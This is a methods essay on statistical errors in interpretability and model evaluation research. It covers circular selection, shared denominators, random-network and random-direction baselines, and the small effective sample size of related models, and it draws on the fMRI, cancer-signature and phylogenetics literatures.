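Neuroscientists argued about this problem in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides a brain scan into 40,000 to 500,000 small cubes, called voxels, and uses blood oxygen to estimate the activity in each. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) collected 55 articles that correlated this activity with people's traits or emotions. One reported a correlation of 0.96. Both measurements are noisy, and Vul and colleagues estimated that even a perfect underlying relation would produce a correlation of at most about 0.74.

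"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" surveyed 55 research teams about how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 answered. Of these, 28 had picked voxels because their activity correlated with the trait being studied, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Their articles accounted for most of the implausibly high correlations.

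Vul and colleagues also simulated 10 people with 10,000 voxels of pure noise. They kept the voxels that correlated positively with a random trait at p < 0.01 and averaged them. The average correlated very highly with the trait, because each selected voxel happened to match the trait in part and averaging canceled the rest of the noise. Averaging the 50 sparse autoencoder features that correlate best with failure rate would have the same effect.

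Selection can also create a false difference between groups. In one study of jealousy, researchers chose a location in the insula, a brain region, because its activity correlated with jealousy in men. The correlation at that location was 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. Similarly, a feature chosen using one model's failures may look specific to that model when researchers test it on a second model.

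In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called the use of one dataset for both selection and analysis "double dipping". They found it in 57 of 134 fMRI papers from five leading journals, according to Begley in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*. Their simulation showed that selecting for one effect can distort a test of another. Conditions A and B had the same true effect. They chose a region that responded more to A than to condition D, then compared A with B in that region. The difference was significant at p < 0.01 because voxels with upward noise in A were more likely to be selected. The distortion disappeared with independent data.

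Critics disputed how serious the problem was. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager argued that testing every voxel in the brain is a valid single-step way to find regions with a reliable correlation. They said that plotting the data from those regions only describes the result, without testing it a second time. In *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, Nichols and Poline (2009) thought the criticism was overstated and that the field already knew its statistical points.

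Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. In the example with 16,384 features and 100 prompts, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be significant after correcting for the number of features. A feature with a true correlation of 0.30 would reach that threshold in about 5% of studies, and those studies would overestimate the correlation by half or more, even though the significance test is valid.

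Five participants in the debate later answered the same questions in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues). Nichols thought that circularity caused few false positives but often biased estimates of effect size. Vul guessed that a third to a half of fMRI papers had at least slight distortions. Four of the five rejected circular estimates as measures of effect size, but Lindquist thought they could be informative when the true effect was large.

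The defense of single-step testing therefore works for a researcher who claims only that some feature is related to failure, but not for a developer who needs to know how many failures a monitor would catch, because that number depends on the size of the effect.

### Selection in recent studies of language models

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much selected effects shrink when measured again. They looked for steps in a model's written reasoning that change its final answer. At each step, they had the model continue from that point 50 times and recorded how often it reached its original answer. This is a behavioral measure rather than an internal metric, but the selection problem is the same because a response can have hundreds of steps. A simple test then flagged steps where the share of continuations reaching the original answer changed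 by significantly more than 10 percentage points.

The test flagged at least one step in 25% of simulated traces in which nothing changed and whose lengths matched those of Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode. For real responses, the 50 continuations were split at random, with one half used to select steps and the other to recheck them. Only about 10% of the flags replicated, and the effects shrank to 15% of their original size. With thinking mode off, responses had fewer steps, and 19% to 36% of the flags replicated across three models. Some true effects will fail to replicate with only 25 continuations, but this doesn't explain the shrinkage, because the second half wasn't used to select the steps.

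Correcting for the number of steps nearly eliminated the false flags, but in simulations the corrected test found a 20-point change at most 5% of the time. Du and colleagues' own method, which pools continuations from neighboring steps and looks for lasting jumps, found such changes 73% to 77% of the time, and 97% to 99% of its selections replicated. Both halves of the data came from the same responses, so this replication rules out sampling noise but doesn't show that the same kinds of steps matter in other responses.

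Testing a metric on new items is a stronger check. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In each of 14 models, it selected the ten heads with the largest effects on moral judgments compared with neutral descriptions. On the items used for selection, these heads' share of the total effect was 1.3 to 2.1 times as large for moral judgments as for neutral descriptions in 13 of the 14 models. On new items, the average ratio was 1.19. Some of the drop may be due to better controls, since the new moral and descriptive prompts had the same format. When moral judgments were compared with judgments about manners, prudence, taste and evidence instead, the ratio was 1.00.

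Liga and colleagues also describe a mirror-image control, which selects heads using the comparison items, the nonmoral judgments. If these heads favor nonmoral judgments as much as the original heads favor moral ones, selection accounts for the whole preference.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the geometry of a sparse autoencoder predicts how easily its features change a model's behavior. For each feature, they found the smallest amplification that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose directions had closer neighbors needed less amplification, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.546 across 73 features. For a null comparison, they shuffled the geometric measurements among the features 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the shuffled correlations was 0.17 to 0.23, depending on the setting.

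This shuffle was done after Khan and colleagues had reduced dictionaries of 16,384 or more features to between 75 and 300. They picked features because they were more active on safety-related prompts and affected the model's output, not because of the correlation, so the shuffle is a reasonable test for the remaining features. The shuffle doesn't account for the fact that they chose the strongest result from about 50 combinations of model, layer, metric and treatment of features that never reached the target. But the strongest of 50 chance correlations over 73 features would average only about 0.3 in magnitude, so that choice can't explain −0.546 either.

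The size and generality of the relation are less certain. A regression on the three metrics made poor predictions for held-out features, with an R² of 0.07 at best. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the coarse scale of amplification levels. On Qwen3-8B, the correlation was positive, at about 0.28, but it disappeared when they excluded the features that never reached the target. Shuffling also treats features as independent, although neighbors in the dictionary may have similar geometry and effects.

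The choice of what to shuffle is crucial in Billa (2026), *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. Billa measured how often a model's intermediate prediction at each layer was correct, and how well adding a direction at that layer pushed the model toward a chosen answer. Across five kinds of task and 26 layers, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.777. Both rise in the late layers, so depth could explain the correlation. Billa shuffled the steering results among the layers of each task 10,000 times and never got a correlation that high.

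That null is too easy to beat because the shuffle removes both the similarity between neighboring layers and the effect of depth. Billa acknowledges the first problem and relies on a partial correlation of 0.507 after adjusting for layer number. But the adjustment is linear, while the intermediate predictions are never correct in the first 16 layers and improve sharply between layers 18 and 24. Any two quantities with that shape would still correlate after a linear adjustment. A better null would keep each result at its own layer and swap whole steering curves between tasks. With five tasks there are only 120 arrangements, so the p-value could not be lower than 0.008.

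In a comparison between concepts, Billa found a correlation of only 0.18 between peak accuracy and steerability across a mixed set of tasks. Billa then built 25 sets of prompts with two possible answers and a consistent format, and found correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on 24 of them in five models. The mixed tasks differed in format and number of answers, so Billa had good reason to redesign them. But all five models were tested on the same concepts, so a new set of concepts would be a better test than a sixth model.

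In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) use correlation only to pick candidate features. They find the feature in each layer that correlates most with success, amplify these features and measure performance on separate test questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the selected features had correlations of 0.140 to 0.336 over 4,000 samples, well above the 0.07 expected from noise. Amplifying them raised Gemma-2 2B's accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%.

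Because the test questions are separate, a poor selection lowers the final score instead of inflating it. For HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Cho and colleagues had only 108 samples for selection. The average refusal rate rose from 46.6% to 73.8%, but its standard deviation across five random splits was 8.8 points, compared with 0.6 on MMLU. A version that also pruned features on a validation set of about 12 prompts had a standard deviation of 20.2 points.

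Cho and colleagues also ran the whole pipeline with shuffled labels. When they limited the model to the four answer letters, amplifying the resulting features gave an MMLU accuracy of 28.6%, near the 25% expected from guessing. Randomly chosen features did equally badly. These controls show that amplifying the wrong features damages the model, but the method's gain has to be judged against the model without amplification. In one run, limiting that model to the four letters raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 55.4%, compared with 56.3% for the full method. Most of the improvement on MMLU could therefore have come from answering in the right format.

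### Remedies

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends setting the criteria for success and failure before collecting data and treating extracted features as candidates until an experiment confirms them.

The basic precaution is to split the data by question, keeping all responses to a question on the same side. Suppose researchers have 30 questions with 25 responses each, and 36% of the variance in outcomes is between questions. They search 16,384 noise features that each take one value per question, as features read at the end of the prompt do. The best feature will have a correlation of about 0.68 with the questions' success rates. If the researchers split the responses at random, both halves will contain the same 30 questions, and the feature will still have a correlation of about 0.38 with single outcomes in the test half. On new questions, its expected correlation is zero.

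Nichols similarly pointed out that two brain scan sessions with the same person are not independent evidence about people in general. If several questions come from one template, splitting by question isn't enough, and the whole template should stay on one side of the split. Splitting also doesn't remove confounding, since a metric that tracks difficulty will track it on new questions too.

Nested cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. For example, the researchers divide the questions into five outer folds and set one aside. They divide the questions in the other four into five inner folds. For each combination of layer, token position and other settings, they train a candidate on four inner folds and score it on the fifth, rotating until each inner fold has been the test set. They choose the combination with the best average score, retrain on all the inner data and score the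 result once on the outer fold. Then they repeat the procedure for the other outer folds. With 96 combinations, this takes 96 × 5 × 5 = 2,400 inner fits and 5 final ones.

The average outer score estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the selection. It doesn't validate any single layer or direction, because each outer fold may select a different one. The five outer scores also come from overlapping training data, so the usual standard error is too small. Any choice made outside the loop, such as dropping a benchmark after seeing its results, is still circular.

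Researchers can test whether a search has found anything by permuting the whole pipeline. They shuffle the outcomes between questions, keeping the responses to each question together, and repeat every step from feature selection to the final score. With 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one, plus one, divided by 1,001. Poldrack, another participant in the imaging debate, recommends simulations like this for checking any proposed analysis. But a low p-value is only evidence that something in the pipeline is related to the outcomes. Shuffling also breaks the link between failure and question difficulty, so a metric that only detects difficulty easily passes the test. The procedure also doesn't correct an inflated effect size.

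To find which features are significant, researchers can use the maximum statistic. After each shuffle, they calculate the correlation for every feature and record only the largest absolute value. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the threshold, and there is at most a 5% chance that any unrelated feature will exceed it. For 16,384 independent features and 100 prompts, the threshold is about 0.45, compared with 0.20 for a single feature chosen in advance. If the features overlap, the threshold falls automatically. A few rarely active features can raise the threshold for all the others, so it helps to exclude them or convert each correlation to its own p-value first.

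The features that pass the corrected threshold still have inflated correlations, and many real ones will miss it. The correction also doesn't help if the comparison is biased. When Liga and colleagues first compared moral prompts with neutral ones, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B passed a permutation test corrected for the number of heads. Nearly every head had a larger effect on the moral prompts. A further comparison in that model showed that moral content wasn't the reason, but it couldn't separate the effects of the neutral prompts' format, possible answers and descriptive content.

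A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate if the researchers fix every detail of the metric before using the set, and use it only once. If they try 20 useless versions of a metric on 100 held-out questions and keep the best, the correlation they report will average about 0.19. Even a single use leaves sampling error. For example, a correlation of 0.30 over 50 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.53. Single use is also hard to guarantee with a public benchmark, because the researchers may have chosen their method after reading in earlier papers which metrics worked on the same questions.

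## Correlations produced by the formula or by any large network

Holding out data doesn't rule out a correlation that comes from the metric's definition, because the same definition applies to the held-out data. Other correlations come from the structure of large networks in general, so almost any metric would show them.

### Two scores with the same denominator

In 1897, the statistician Karl Pearson showed that two unrelated quantities become correlated when a researcher divides both by a third. Suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independent, and let v stand for each one's standard deviation divided by its mean. If X₃ is 10% above its average, both X₁/X₃ and X₂/X₃ will tend to be about 10% below theirs. For small variations, the correlation between the two ratios is approximately

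r = v₃² / √[(v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²)]

If all three vary equally in relative terms, this is v² / (2v²) = 0.5. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* gives the example of measuring three bones of the human skeleton and grouping the measurements in threes at random. The ratios of two of the bones to the third would still have a correlation of about 0.5.

In studies of language models, the shared denominator is often response length. Suppose a metric is a feature's peak activation divided by the number of tokens, and the failure rate is unsupported claims per token. Suppose also that the peak, the number of unsupported claims and the length are unrelated to one another, with v = 0.2 for the first two and 0.4 for length. The two scores will still correlate at about 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8.

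Dividing by length is correct when both numerators grow in proportion to it, as sums over tokens often do. The undivided totals then share length as a factor, so they correlate by the same formula. Dividing only one score can also produce a spurious correlation. If a quantity is independent of length and varies as much as length does in relative terms, dividing it by length gives a score that correlates with length at about −0.71, and so with any failure rate that depends on length.

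An ordinary permutation test misses this problem because, after the finished ratios are shuffled, the paired ratios no longer share a denominator. If the numerators don't depend on length, researchers can instead shuffle the numerators among the responses, leave each response's length in place, and recompute the ratios. Any correlations that remain show how much correlation the division itself produces.

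### Metrics that contain the outcome

Suppose a model answers two-choice questions by sampling from its output probabilities, and the metric is the probability of the correct choice. Over many answers, the failure rate on each question is one minus the metric, so the correlation between metric and failure rate is −1 for any model. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, using the metric to predict whether a single answer is wrong gives an AUROC of 0.83. If the model instead always picks the more probable choice, the AUROC is 1.

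The overlap is harder to notice when the metric comes from an earlier layer. Billa's measure is the accuracy of a layer's intermediate predictions, which at the last layer equals the model's accuracy. Its correlation with failure would probably be stronger in later layers, partly because their predictions are closer to the output.

A useful check is whether someone could calculate the metric without the answer key. The logit gap doesn't require the key, so its relation with failure is a real finding about the model. But the output probabilities are enough to calculate it, so a metric from deeper inside the network needs to predict failure better than the logit gap does.

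### An audit of neural collapse

In neural collapse, the activations for each class shrink toward a single point, and the class averages spread out at equal angles. Researchers first documented this pattern in classifiers late in training. A July 2026 paper on neural collapse in language models includes an audit of its earlier version, which claimed that a similar pattern appears when tokens are grouped into categories.

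The earlier version measured the variance within categories relative to the distance between category averages. The standard measure divides the variance by the squared distance, so the units cancel, but the earlier version divided it by the fourth power of the distance. If every activation became eight times as large, the numerator would rise 64-fold and the denominator 4,096-fold, so the metric would fall to 1/64 of its value even though the points' relative positions hadn't changed.

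The researchers had found that this metric improved 145-fold with scale within a model family and ranked the models perfectly by perplexity (ρ = 1.0). Larger models usually have longer activation lists and predict text better, so a metric that depends on list length can easily produce this ranking. The largest Pythia model has 4,096 dimensions and the smallest has 512, a ratio of 8, and the researchers attribute a factor of 64 to the square of this ratio. That assumes distances grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. If the individual entries stayed the same size, distances would grow with the square root of the number of dimensions, and the factor would be 8.

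The stronger evidence is that the trend became flat or slightly reversed under the standard measure. The earlier version also included a control that grouped tokens by part of speech instead of by clustering. The control showed the same improvement because it used the same formula, and it reversed in the same way.

Another claim relied on the average cosine between category averages. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and equal spreading of 10 categories would give −0.111. The researchers had measured about −0.10. But they had first subtracted the overall mean, which makes the K category vectors sum to zero. The squared length of that sum is also zero, so

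0 = Σ|vₖ|² + Σ vⱼ·vₖ, with the second sum over all pairs j ≠ k

If the vectors have equal lengths, the first sum is K|v|² and the second has K(K − 1) terms, so the average cosine between pairs of vectors must be −1/(K − 1). For K = 10, that is −0.111, whatever the model has learned. Random groupings of the same tokens scored as well or better.

The revised paper describes two further errors:

- **Clustering:** Variance within clusters was hundreds of times smaller than in shuffled groups. Random data with the same covariance and no linguistic structure produced 57% to 92% of that ratio, because clustering an uneven cloud of points always yields compact groups. The real data exceeded this null by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.75.
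- **Missing values:** A detector of unfamiliar text had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97, but only about 500 frequent tokens had their own scores and all others received a default value. When the researchers scored only the frequent tokens, the AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.45. The detector had been counting rare tokens.

The researchers withdrew the earlier version before review. They found the clustering error later, when they tested the one claim about size that still held after the audit.

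The revised paper reports a new positive correlation, across token categories, between how much context helps to choose the next token and how widely the token averages are spread. Since a model computes its output probabilities from its activations, this correlation could also result from how the two measures are calculated. To test this, the researchers correlated one model's information measure with another model's spread, and found a median rank correlation of 0.76 across 12 pairings of four models. A formula applied to one model's activations can't explain that result, but a property of the text that affects both models could.

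### The dead salmon and the untrained network

Researchers in a well-known neuroscience study put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that predicted social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar findings from neural networks with random weights.

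Their main example uses BERT, an early language model from Google. They averaged its activations over each of 1,000 passages from film reviews and trained a linear probe at each layer to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. They then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies at any layer.

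Such a probe can work on a random network because the network still turns each word into its own list of numbers. The average of these lists over a review keeps some information about which words occurred, so the probe can learn that "awful" usually means a negative review.

Méloux and colleagues propose this comparison as a general test. They calculate the p-value as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels, so 20 networks are enough to reach p = 0.048. They applied the test to two other probing tasks:

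- **Parts of speech:** BERT's probes again beat a simple baseline, but only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and the effects were much smaller.
- **Locations:** Probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m. The word embeddings, which are the vectors that enter the first layer, already gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Passing them through random layers lowered this to 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above that null.

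Comparing a probe on a trained model with one on an untrained copy measures what training added, so a layer can contain the information even if the probe does no better on the trained model. To test a failure probe this way, researchers would use activations from the untrained copy but keep the trained model's failures as labels. If the probe did equally well, the words of the prompt would be enough to explain its success, and a text classifier might predict the failures just as well.

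Some metrics distinguish trained networks from untrained ones better than others. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each feature and then used the description to predict where the feature was active. In many settings, these predictions scored similarly for trained and random networks. But only the trained models had features that responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. *SAEBench* (2025) found clearer differences on most of its measures. Probes on the residual stream were 94% accurate in a trained model and 84% accurate in a random one.

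Méloux and colleagues distinguish four kinds of error behind such findings. One is estimation error, where a new sample would give a different explanation. Another is misspecification, where no explanation of the permitted type fits, for example when a linear probe is used on a nonlinear relation. A third is a mismatch between estimate and claim, which occurs when a probe shows that information is present and researchers conclude that the model uses it.

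They consider the fourth, non-identifiability, the root cause. It means that incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. Suppose a network copies its input to units A and B and outputs 1 if either is 1. Keeping only A or only B preserves the behavior. More data of the same kind can't determine which unit matters, but setting each unit separately shows that both do. The comparison with random networks doesn't solve this, since both explanations could pass it.

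Méloux and colleagues also answer alternative views. Some researchers expect better methods to fix the failures, but they point out that many fixes so far, such as random baselines, have been statistical. Realists, who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm, still need evidence that rules out the others. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple. A purely descriptive use of statistics supports descriptive claims, but not the claim that a component performs a certain step.

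The fifth view is that explanations should be judged by their practical usefulness. Méloux and colleagues reply that a test of usefulness also needs a null hypothesis and a measure of uncertainty. This reply is weaker for monitors than for explanations, because a developer who only wants to catch failures can use a probe even if it would work equally well on an untrained network. In that case, though, a text classifier may require fewer resources.

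### Random gene signatures

Cancer researchers had the same problem with gene signatures, which combine the activity of a set of genes into one score. Many studies found that a signature of some biological process predicted survival and concluded that the process was important in human cancer. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested three signatures with no obvious connection to cancer on 295 patients and found that all three predicted survival. One signature came from the blood of people who had laughed after a meal, and another came from the brains of mice that had lost fights.

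They then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of genes of the same size. Twenty-eight of the 47 were not significantly better than random sets, and 11 were worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significant predictors.

The signatures are associated with survival mainly because tumors differ in how fast their cells divide. Fast division is a sign of poor prognosis, and it affects the activity of many genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from healthy tissue, and 58% of the measured genes correlated significantly with it in the tumors. Adjusting for the index removed nearly all of the signatures' association with survival. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature didn't solve the problem, because so many other genes carried the same information.

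Large signatures do better because averaging cancels what is particular to each gene. If k genes each correlate with cell division at a and are otherwise independent, their average correlates with it at

√[ka² / (1 + (k − 1)a²)]

With a = 0.2, the correlation with cell division rises from 0.20 for one gene to 0.54 for 10 genes and 0.90 for 100. If cell division correlates with the outcome at 0.3, the expected correlation with the outcome is 0.06 for one gene and 0.27 for 100. With 295 patients, a correlation needs to reach about 0.11 to be significant.

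*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three unrelated signatures had weak effects, came from one group of patients and didn't have to predict in a particular direction. They did have weaker effects than the typical published signature. But requiring a direction would only halve the 90%, and Venet and colleagues repeated their main comparison in a second group of patients. Across both groups and two outcomes, only 29% to 40% of published signatures beat the best 5% of random ones. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* reports that, judged by an empirical p-value, published signatures are more significant than random ones and most random signatures are not significant. This supports changing the null, which Venet and colleagues also recommended.

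### Random directions in a model

Activations can have a similar structure. Suppose one component accounts for a share w of their total variance and correlates with failure at ρ, while the rest of the variance is spread over thousands of dimensions that are unrelated to failure. A direction drawn uniformly at random then has a correlation with failure of about

r = ρg√w / √(wg² + 1 − w)

where g is a draw from a standard normal distribution. If w = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, half of all random directions have a correlation above 0.22 in one direction or the other. With 1,000 prompts, about seven in eight would be significant at the 0.05 level. A p-value that assumes no relation therefore says little about the direction the researcher chose.

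The matching control is to calculate the same correlation for many random directions and see how the chosen one ranks. Uniformly random directions of length one are inadequate because, in a model with 4,096 dimensions, they lie only slightly along the dominant component, so their scores vary much less than those of a direction close to it. To match the variance better, researchers can multiply each prompt's centered activations by a random number, add the results and rescale the sum to length one. In the example, nearly all directions made this way correlate with failure at almost 0.40. A chosen direction with a correlation of 0.38 would beat more than 99% of the uniform directions but only about 4% of those built from activations. It would still predict failure, but the result wouldn't support a claim that it represents something specific, such as deception.

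*SteerCheck* (2026) uses both kinds of null and draws the second from the eight components with the most variance. It adds a third for directions that are averages of differences between paired prompts. This null flips the sign of each difference at random, which keeps the pairs and the method of construction but removes the consistent link to the label. The resulting directions can still partly align with the original, so the study also measures that overlap.

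Probes on random neurons can also perform as well as probes on selected ones if they use enough neurons. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of hallucinations in medical answers, probes on the neurons that looked most important outperformed probes on random neurons mainly when both used fewer than about 50 neurons. At about 300 neurons, the two performed equally well.

Random directions can also serve as a control when researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behavior. *CogBias* (2026) compared learned directions for reducing cognitive biases with 100 random directions of the same length and found no significant difference in any of the eight combinations of direction and model. In the combination with the largest gap, bias fell by 0.116 with the learned direction and 0.087 with random ones. With only 50 test samples per type of bias, the study could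 have missed a modest advantage. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), learned vectors scored 65.87 on a multilingual mathematics test, against 62.43 for random vectors of equal length, and did better in 10 of 12 languages. Comparing the learned vectors only with the unmodified model would not have shown how small that advantage was.

### Choosing a null comparison

Each null keeps some features of the study and destroys others. A metric that beats it must depend on something the null destroyed.

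| Null comparison | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure labels shuffled between questions | Activations and the full analysis | Is the metric related to failure for any reason? |
| Labels shuffled among responses to one question | Each question's failure rate | Is there a relation beyond difficulty? |
| Uniformly random directions | Length of the direction | Is this direction better than an arbitrary one? |
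| Random directions matched to the activations' variance | Length and typical variance | Is it better than the directions in which activations vary most? |
| Random rotation of the activations | All distances and angles | Does the result depend on particular neurons? |
| Untrained weights | Architecture and input words | Did training contribute anything? |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | Architecture and word vectors | Did the trained layers add anything? |
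| Partly trained checkpoints | Architecture and some learning | When in training did the relation appear? |

Shuffling can also preserve a suspected confounder. In the neural collapse paper, the average correlation between the size of a category's vector and how often its tokens occur was −0.61 across 14 models. Shuffling tokens only among others of similar frequency still gave a correlation of −0.44, so most of the original correlation came from the frequency of individual tokens.

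Results also differ between untrained networks. Heap and colleagues compared a model's original starting weights with new random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained ones. The matched weights gave results closer to those of the trained model, perhaps because the size of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer. An untrained language model fails almost every question, so its own failure rate isn't useful.

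Partly trained checkpoints avoid some of these problems, but they differ from the final model in more than ability. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between token categories peaked within the first 512 training steps at about two to three times its final value. A final model could therefore score lower than an early checkpoint on a metric that tracks this structure, even though it makes fewer errors. Researchers should also confirm that the checkpoints differ from one another. The neural collapse researchers downloaded eight checkpoints for Pythia-2.8B that were all copies of the final model, and they noticed only because the metric never changed.

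## Comparing a handful of related models

A metric that beats every suitable null comparison on one model may still not help researchers choose between models. A comparison across models has only one data point per model, and researchers can rarely test more than a few dozen models, many of them from the same families.

### Intervals and power

The usual confidence interval for a correlation comes from Fisher's transformation,

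z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

With n independent data points, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). A correlation of 0.8 gives z = 1.10. With eight models the standard error is 1/√5 = 0.45, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.98. Converting these limits back to correlations gives 0.22 to 0.96. The table shows the interval for a correlation of 0.8 with other numbers of models.

| Independent models | 95% interval for r = 0.8 |
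|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

A study needs about 85 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the 0.05 level, 29 for a correlation of 0.5 and 10 for 0.8. With eight models, only observed correlations above 0.71 are significant. If the true correlation is 0.5, about 23% of eight-model studies will get a significant result, and all of those will overestimate the correlation by at least 0.2. Small brain-imaging studies overestimated correlations in the same way.

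*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how unstable such correlations can be. Across 21 models, the correlation between general capability and misalignment was −0.45. Adding 19 newer models weakened it to −0.16. Among the newer models, the correlation was +0.54 in a batch of six and +0.01 in the other batch of 13. Chance could account for all these differences because the intervals are wide. The interval for the original 21 models runs from −0.74 to −0.02, and the interval for the batch of six runs from −0.48 to 0.94.

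### Why related models count for less

These calculations assume independent models. If n models come from families of m models each, the effective number for a correlation is roughly

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1) ρₓ ρᵧ]

Here ρₓ is the correlation between the metric values of two models from the same family, and ρᵧ is the correlation between their failure rates. This is the same approximation used earlier for several responses to one question. Survey statisticians use a similar correction for averages, with one correlation instead of a product, and *GYROval* (2026) applies that correction to language models. The correction for a correlation uses the product because two models repeat the same evidence only if they resemble each other on both measures.

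With both correlations at 0.9, 12 models in three families of four count as 12 / (1 + 3 × 0.81) = 3.5 independent models. A correlation of 0.8 across 12 independent models has an interval of 0.42 to 0.94. With 3.5, the interval runs from −0.93 to above 0.99, which excludes almost no possible value. The 12 models would count as about five if the failure rates of family members correlated at only 0.5, and as 12 if those rates didn't correlate at all, however similar the metric values were.

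Three families are too few to estimate ρₓ and ρᵧ well or to give reliable clustered standard errors. *GYROval* puts the false positive rate at 8% to 12%, instead of the intended 5%, even with 11 to 20 clusters, one per model.

The biologist Joseph Felsenstein made the same argument about species in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985). Suppose 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. Two traits may be unrelated within each group but correlate strongly across all 40 species because the two groups' ancestors happened to differ in both. The 40 species provide little more evidence than two would. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) notes that the effective sample size can fall to one in extreme cases. A study of 20 fine-tuned versions of each of two base models would have the same problem.

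*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) is a less extreme case. It compares how 12 models represent 21 emotions. The models form six pairs, each with a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions. One metric, anisotropy, measures how closely the activations for unrelated sentences point in the same direction. Its rank correlation with the width of the residual stream was −0.88, and Jeong reports p = 0.0001 for 12 models. But the two models in each pair have the same width, and in five of the six pairs their emotion geometry correlated at about 0.92 or more. Counting each pair as one model raises p to about 0.02, above the threshold of 0.0125 that corrects for the study's four tests. Jeong treats the size of the correlations as the main evidence, and a relation this strong may well be real, but treating the 12 models as independent overstates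 its certainty.

Studies disagree on whether models from the same family make more similar errors than models from different families. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. Their patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.67 on average within families and 0.53 between them. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 models on estimation problems correlated at 0.83, but errors were not distinguishably more alike within families than between them.

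*Hidden Clones* also calculates that its 17 models are equivalent to only 2.86 independent voters. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) found that 16 models' interpretations of the same psychotherapy case were as diverse as 1.69 distinct interpretations, compared with 1.43 for repeated answers from one model. These numbers matter when combining the models' answers, but they can't replace n_eff. An error that all the models share doesn't affect a correlation across them because it doesn't make them differ, so only the extra similarity within families reduces n_eff.

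That extra similarity can be large for safety failures. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that a model's developer accounted for roughly 34% of the variation in one safety ranking and 57% in another, after adjusting for capability.

Comparing models in pairs can make a sample look larger than it is. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. Their 38 models form 703 pairs, which are not independent because each model appears in 37 of them. Treating the pairs as independent would make any correlation beyond about 0.07 count as significant, so Tieman and Markou computed their intervals by resampling models instead of pairs. The correlation was negative, as expected, on all ten benchmarks and averaged −0.216, but the interval excluded zero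 on only four.

### General capability as a common cause

General capability can create a correlation across models, just as difficulty can create one across questions. More capable models make fewer mistakes, and they tend to be larger and to have trained on more data, which changes their activations. Suppose a metric correlates with capability at 0.8 and the failure rate correlates with capability at −0.8. If nothing else connects the metric and the failure rate, they will correlate at −0.64.

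Controlling for capability requires more models than many studies have. With n models and one control variable, the standard error on Fisher's scale rises to 1/√(n − 4). For eight models, a partial correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of −0.75 to 0.75, so it can't show that capability explains the whole correlation between the metric and the failure rate.

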